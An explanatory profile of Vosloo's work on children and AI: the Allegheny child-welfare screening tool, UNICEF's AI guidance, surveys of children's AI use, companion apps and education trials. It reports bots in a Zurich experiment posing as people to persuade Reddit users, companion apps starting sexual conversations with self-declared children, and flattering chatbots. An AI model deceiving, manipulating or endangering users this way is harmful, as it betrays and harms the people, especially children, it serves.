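Two weeks later, in his ICTworks column, Vosloo chose a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, as an example of how to do this well. The county received about 15,000 calls a year about children's welfare and couldn't investigate them all. The tool combined records from housing, courts, schools and other services into a risk score to help staff decide which calls to investigate. Before the county introduced it, staff flagged 48% of the lowest-risk families for investigation and passed over 27% of the highest-risk ones.

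Vosloo was most impressed by the county's openness. It owned the algorithm, published a description of the data, commissioned an ethical review and a validation study, and held public meetings where residents could question the plan. He called Rhema Vaithianathan, a researcher on the project, its "rock star data storyteller".

He made two important errors in his description. He wrote that the score predicts future abuse, but it predicts whether a court will remove the child from home within two years, which depends on what officials do as well as what parents do. He also wrote that staff must investigate the highest-scoring calls, but a supervisor can override that default.

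Vosloo advised readers to watch a Stanford evaluation then under way. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that the county opened more White children's cases for services, which narrowed the gap with Black children. The evaluators found no sign that individual screeners had become more consistent.

The most detailed evidence since then is also favourable. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, studied almost 80,000 neglect referrals from before and after the tool's introduction in 2016. Before the tool, screeners were 11 percentage points more likely to send a referral for investigation if it involved a Black child. The tool cut that gap by about 3 points, and cut the gap in removals from home within three months by about 1.7 points,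 or 48%. Screeners also missed fewer serious cases with the tool, among both Black and White children.

Vaithianathan's part in the project is a reason to want independent confirmation, but the removals result is fairly convincing. The researchers got similar figures when their comparison group was abuse referrals, which state law requires the county to investigate whatever their score. Some of the racial gap remained, and most of the improvement came from the default to investigate high-scoring families, so a tool that only displays a score might do less.

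Critics have concentrated on the tool's design. *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, used data and model weights from the county. The tool gives each household the score of its highest-scoring child. In the auditors' example, a family counts as high risk because a 15-year-old scores 18, although the call was about a 5-year-old who scores 5. Under this rule, the tool would have labelled 33% of Black households high risk, compared with 20% of other households.

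The auditors also objected to some of the data. When they retrained the model without juvenile probation records, which cover Black children disproportionately, its accuracy hardly changed, going from 0.739 to 0.737 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A record of using behavioural health services could by itself raise a person's score by up to three points. According to HRDAG (2023), the US Department of Justice shared the ACLU's concern that the tool was flagging parents with disabilities.

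These findings are compatible with the favourable studies. Those studies compare the tool with the screeners' earlier decisions, while the auditors compare it with other ways of building it, so the tool could be fairer than what came before and still less fair than it could easily have been. The deeper disagreement is about whether investigations help or harm. The gap narrowed partly because the county investigated more high-risk White families. That is an improvement if investigations protect children, but much less of one if, as the auditors argue, the system often harms the families it investigates.

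Allegheny had the storyteller Vosloo asked for, and its openness helped outside activists challenge the tool. But the model permanently flagged parents who had once been in the county jail, even without a conviction, and the auditors found that families had no meaningful way to contest their scores.

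## What has he done at UNICEF, and what does he argue about children and AI?

Vosloo led UNICEF's AI for Children project and co-wrote the first version of its guidance for governments and companies. In 2025 he began warning, in signed articles, that chatbots could harm children's development and learning. Surveys show that many children already use AI, but researchers know much less about how it affects them.

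### The 2020 draft

UNICEF began working on AI and children in 2019, with funding from Finland's foreign ministry. In a 2021 UN News interview, *Digital Child's Play*, Vosloo said his team had looked at national AI strategies and company policies and found too little attention to children. According to the project's web page, *AI for children*, governments that mentioned children mostly wanted to prepare them for jobs in an AI economy.

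The first result was a draft, UNICEF's *Policy guidance on AI for children* (2020). Vosloo wrote it with his UNICEF colleague Melanie Penagos, Virginia Dignum of Umeå University in Sweden, and Klara Pigmans of ALLAI. A notice at the front says the views are the authors' and not necessarily UNICEF's, so readers can fairly treat the draft as partly his own work. UNICEF had held workshops with more than 200 experts and officials from 39 countries, and with almost 250 children in Brazil, Chile, South Africa, Sweden and the United States.

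*Policy Guidance on AI for Children* aims to explain what existing AI principles mean for children, rather than add to the more than 160 sets its authors counted. It takes three aims from the Convention on the Rights of the Child: to protect children, to provide fairly for their needs, and to let them take part in developing and using AI. From these it derives nine requirements for child-centred AI, each with recommendations.

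The authors summarized the requirement on transparency and accountability in a child's voice: "I need to know how AI impacts me." The requirement on preparing children for AI covers technical and social skills, and the authors suggested that countries help teachers assess their own knowledge of AI. They also considered children who never use AI themselves, because automated systems already influenced decisions about families' welfare payments and housing, much as Allegheny County's tool influenced decisions about whether to investigate families.

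### Pilots, version 2 and version 3

UNICEF published the draft in September 2020, asked for comments and invited governments and companies to try it. Eight organisations in six countries tried it, including the clothing company H&M Group, and UNICEF published a case study on each. According to UNICEF's *Global Forum on AI for Children*, the agency launched version 2 at that online event, held on 30 November and 1 December 2021, where the pilot organisations also described what they had learned.

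Version 3 followed in December 2025, after another round of consultation and a UNICEF study of children and their caregivers in twelve countries. It has ten requirements, the first of which is new and covers regulation, oversight and compliance. UNICEF also changed a requirement about giving governments and businesses knowledge of children's rights, which is now about respecting those rights in practice.

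UNICEF's web page for its *Guidance on AI and children* lists the main additions, including AI companions, child labour in the AI supply chain, illegal material in training data, AI-generated sexual images of children, environmental damage and the use of AI in war. The text of version 3 (2025) applies to systems that children use even if the makers didn't intend them for children. This brings in general chatbots, which would otherwise fall outside the guidance.

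UNICEF names no individual authors for versions 2 and 3 on that web page, and in a 2026 brief it cites only the Innocenti office for version 3. Vosloo probably had a large part in both, because he led the project, wrote an article with Penagos announcing version 2, and wrote about the coming recommendations on companions before version 3 appeared. But there is no good evidence that he wrote any particular passage in either version.

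### Three signals about chatbots

His own views are easier to find in his signed articles. In *Beyond algorithms* (2025), Vosloo and Cecile Aptel, his colleague at UNICEF Innocenti, named three signals that chatbots might change how children grow up. Chatbots were spreading around the world, becoming more persuasive, and starting to contact users instead of waiting for a question.

Their best-supported argument is about scale. They expected chatbots to reach children through apps children already had. Meta, for example, was adding its assistant to WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook. In the UK, the share of 13- to 18-year-olds using generative AI had risen from 37% in 2023 to 77% in 2024.

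A year later, in June 2026, UNICEF published figures from poorer countries in *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents*, a brief Vosloo drafted with Hélène Guillou and Daniel Kardefelt Winther. UNICEF and the polling company Ipsos surveyed about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 and about 1,000 parents or caregivers in each of ten countries, including Brazil, Jordan, Mexico, Pakistan and Serbia. On average, 38% of the children had used AI at least once, which UNICEF estimates represents at least 20 million children. The figure ranged from 18% to 50% across the countries.

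The surveys ended in early 2025, so the true figures are almost certainly higher now. The paper also describes a "stark" divide between these countries and Europe, where around seven in ten children reported using generative AI. A note acknowledges that the European survey took place about a year later, which could explain part of the gap. But the ten-country survey left out children who don't use the internet, and including them would widen the gap.

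The evidence on persuasion is thinner. Vosloo and Aptel relied mainly on an unauthorised experiment by University of Zurich researchers, whose bots posed as people on a Reddit debating forum. The bots guessed users' age, gender and politics from their profiles and adapted their arguments to fit. Their comments were three to six times as persuasive as people's. As Vosloo and Aptel acknowledged, the study did not involve children, so it could not show whether they are easier to persuade, though that is a reasonable worry. People who join a debating forum may also be unusually willing to change their minds.

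Companion apps were already sending unprompted messages and voice notes in 2025, and Vosloo and his co-authors thought general chatbots might soon do the same. They saw some benefits, such as encouragement for children who lack steady guidance. They also gave the example of a shy child who becomes more withdrawn from talking only to chatbots, which flatter the child and never disagree. This harm is plausible, but they offered no measurements of it. They wrote that the effects of generative AI on this generation "will stay for life", which is much too strong given their own point that little is known about long-term effects.

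Vosloo and Aptel wanted age limits, clear notice that a child is talking to a machine, limits on persuasive techniques, and a way for families to seek redress. They also argued that companies should withhold aspects of the technology from children when there is doubt. Almost everything about the long-term effects is in doubt, so a strict reading would rule out most chatbots, including useful ones. The rule makes more sense for particular features, such as unprompted messages or romantic role-play.

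The 2026 brief also shows concern about restricting children too much. Children whose parents restricted their online activities were less likely to have used AI, and the brief treats this as a sign of "over restriction". But using AI less isn't a harm in itself. Age may also explain some of the link, since parents may restrict younger children more, and younger children used AI less in nearly every country surveyed.

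### AI companions

An AI companion is a chatbot designed to form and maintain a relationship with its user. In *The risky new world of tech's friendliest bots* (Firmino and Vosloo, 2025), Vosloo interviewed Samia Firmino about her findings on the risks. She had looked at more than 100 companions and analysed 11 in depth for her thesis at the Geneva Graduate Institute.

Firmino told the apps she tested that she was a child. Most gave replies that raised serious safety concerns, and some began explicit sexual conversations straight away. Only one had strong protections. It asked her age, adjusted its answers and urged her to report harmful behaviour. Many relied on users to state their own age, and several let her in without any check. None of the apps she reviewed had disclosed an assessment of its effects on data protection or children's rights.

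A sample of 11 is too small to show how common such behaviour is across the market, and companies may have changed their apps since. But it shows that some companies were offering children dangerous products, and the one safer app suggests that they could have done better. Firmino also claims that constant approval from a companion may lead to dependency or stop children learning to handle disagreement. She bases this on the design of the apps and on research into child development, and didn't follow children over time to see whether it happened.

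It is hard to say how many children use AI this way. Firmino and Vosloo cite a 2024 American survey in which 15% of teenagers had used generative AI for companionship. Seven months later, Duncan and Vosloo (2026), in *Skills for an AI world*, reported that over half of American teenagers regularly used AI for "companion-like interactions". The broader wording probably explains much of the difference.

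The ten-country survey included a narrower question about asking AI for advice on "things that worry you". On average, 11% of the children who used AI had done this, with a high of 21% in one country. In a statement that month, UNICEF (2026) put the number at more than 2 million children, "or 1 in 10". That proportion applies to children who used AI, and among all the children surveyed it is about 1 in 25 (4%). Asking a chatbot for advice also doesn't mean having a relationship with it, so the survey can't show how many children depend on one.

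UNICEF published a separate policy brief on AI companions, *When AI becomes a friend*, in June 2026. It compares the rules in six jurisdictions and finds that few places had adopted measures specifically for chatbots. UNICEF wants regulators to prevent harm instead of reacting to it, which is close to what Vosloo and Aptel had argued. But the brief came from UNICEF's child protection staff, and there is no sign that Vosloo wrote it.

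### The third digital divide

Vosloo's most personal argument about AI is on education. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Exacerbating the Third Digital Divide in Educational Technology?* (2025), he took up an idea from Michael Trucano, who writes about technology in education. Trucano's third digital divide separates people who have both technology and someone to help them use it from people who have only the technology. Vosloo agreed, but doubted that the divide was still neatly between rich and poor, because students at leading American universities were using AI to write assignments and lecturers were using it to mark them.

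He thought the temptation might be greater in poor countries, where classes are often very large and many teachers have had little training or support. To show how easy it was, he asked the assistant in WhatsApp to write a short assignment as a pupil and then mark it as a teacher. The assistant did both in less than a minute and gave its own work an A, but it couldn't do the same in Zulu.

Vosloo had long seen an advantage in how easily phones spread technology, without training or new equipment. Now phones could also bring AI to pupils before schools had decided what to do about it. If children used AI to avoid the work of learning, he warned, countries with weak schools would be "hollowed out further". He wanted education systems to change how they teach and assess, and suggested that the third divide might also separate countries that adapted quickly from those that didn't.

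The 2026 survey supports Trucano's original point. Only 12% of parents and caregivers had used AI, compared with 38% of children, which means many children had the technology at home without an adult who was familiar with it. Homework was the most common reason for using AI, given by 60% of the children who used it, or about 23% of all the children surveyed.

But the survey doesn't distinguish between children who had AI explain their homework and those who had AI do it, which was the question Vosloo had raised the year before. When the results came out, a commentator on Polskie Radio said that some pupils generate essays "thoughtlessly", while others use AI to understand difficult topics. Duncan and Vosloo cite a Mexican survey in which only 8% of high school students regularly checked whether AI's answers were accurate, which suggests that careless use is common.

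For a second article in May 2026, Duncan and Vosloo drew on early results from consultations with 97 children in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Egypt, Mozambique, Rwanda and Senegal. Children in four of the five countries also worried that overusing AI would make people lazy or weaken their thinking. They wanted to learn to check what AI told them. The group is small, and some of the Egyptian children were already on an AI skills course, so their views may not be typical.

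Randomized trials give better evidence about learning, but two from 2026 found opposite effects. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone...* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reported that eight weeks of teacher-led work with Google's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a typical year's progress. Stronger students gained the most. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) covered the courses of 30 instructors at an American university. Sections with access to an AI tutor had final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than other sections of the same course.

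The trials differed in age group, country and teaching, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. The Sierra Leone result suggests that AI needn't replace learning even in a poor country, at least when a teacher leads the lessons. That fits Trucano's emphasis on people, although the result comes from a company testing its own product. The American result raises doubts about Vosloo's emphasis on speed, because the university had already built AI into its courses and the students did worse. How a school adapts probably matters more than how fast. Neither trial tested what worried Vosloo most, children using ordinary chatbots at home with nobody to guide them.

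### Has the guidance changed anything?

UNICEF's guidance is voluntary, which is the obvious objection to it. The 2020 draft could only "invite and challenge" governments and businesses to use it. Its recommendations are general so that they suit different countries, but this makes it easier for a company to claim that it complies.

UNICEF responded by helping people apply the guidance. It ran the pilots, and in 2021 it published a roadmap for policymakers, a planning sheet for software teams, and guides for parents and teenagers. The pilots were a sensible way to test whether the advice was usable, but the organisations had volunteered, so they were probably more interested in children's rights than most. Eight case studies also can't establish whether the guidance made children safer, because that would take a comparison with similar products whose makers hadn't used it.

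The clearest sign of influence is in Scotland, where the government formally adopted the guidance as part of its national AI strategy, according to Vosloo and Penagos's 2021 UNICEF article, *Growing up in an AI world*. This shows that the government found the guidance useful, though adopting it is much easier than enforcing it.

Progress elsewhere seems slow. In 2020, Vosloo and his co-authors complained that children were using AI systems that nobody had designed for them. In November 2025, ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, published a joint statement on AI and children's rights with the same complaint about most AI tools. The guidance clearly hadn't made child-centred design the norm, but it may still have helped, since many more children were using AI by then and companies were releasing new products quickly.

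UNICEF now puts more emphasis on binding rules. On 1 December 2026, its head, Catherine Russell, called for stronger government oversight of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *UNICEF chief urges tighter AI regulation to protect children* (2026). The agency also joined partners at the UN General Assembly to promote independent evaluation of AI that puts children first, according to its *Putting children at the centre of independent AI evaluation* (2026). Regularly repeating tests like Firmino's on the most popular chatbots would at least show whether companies were making them safer for children.
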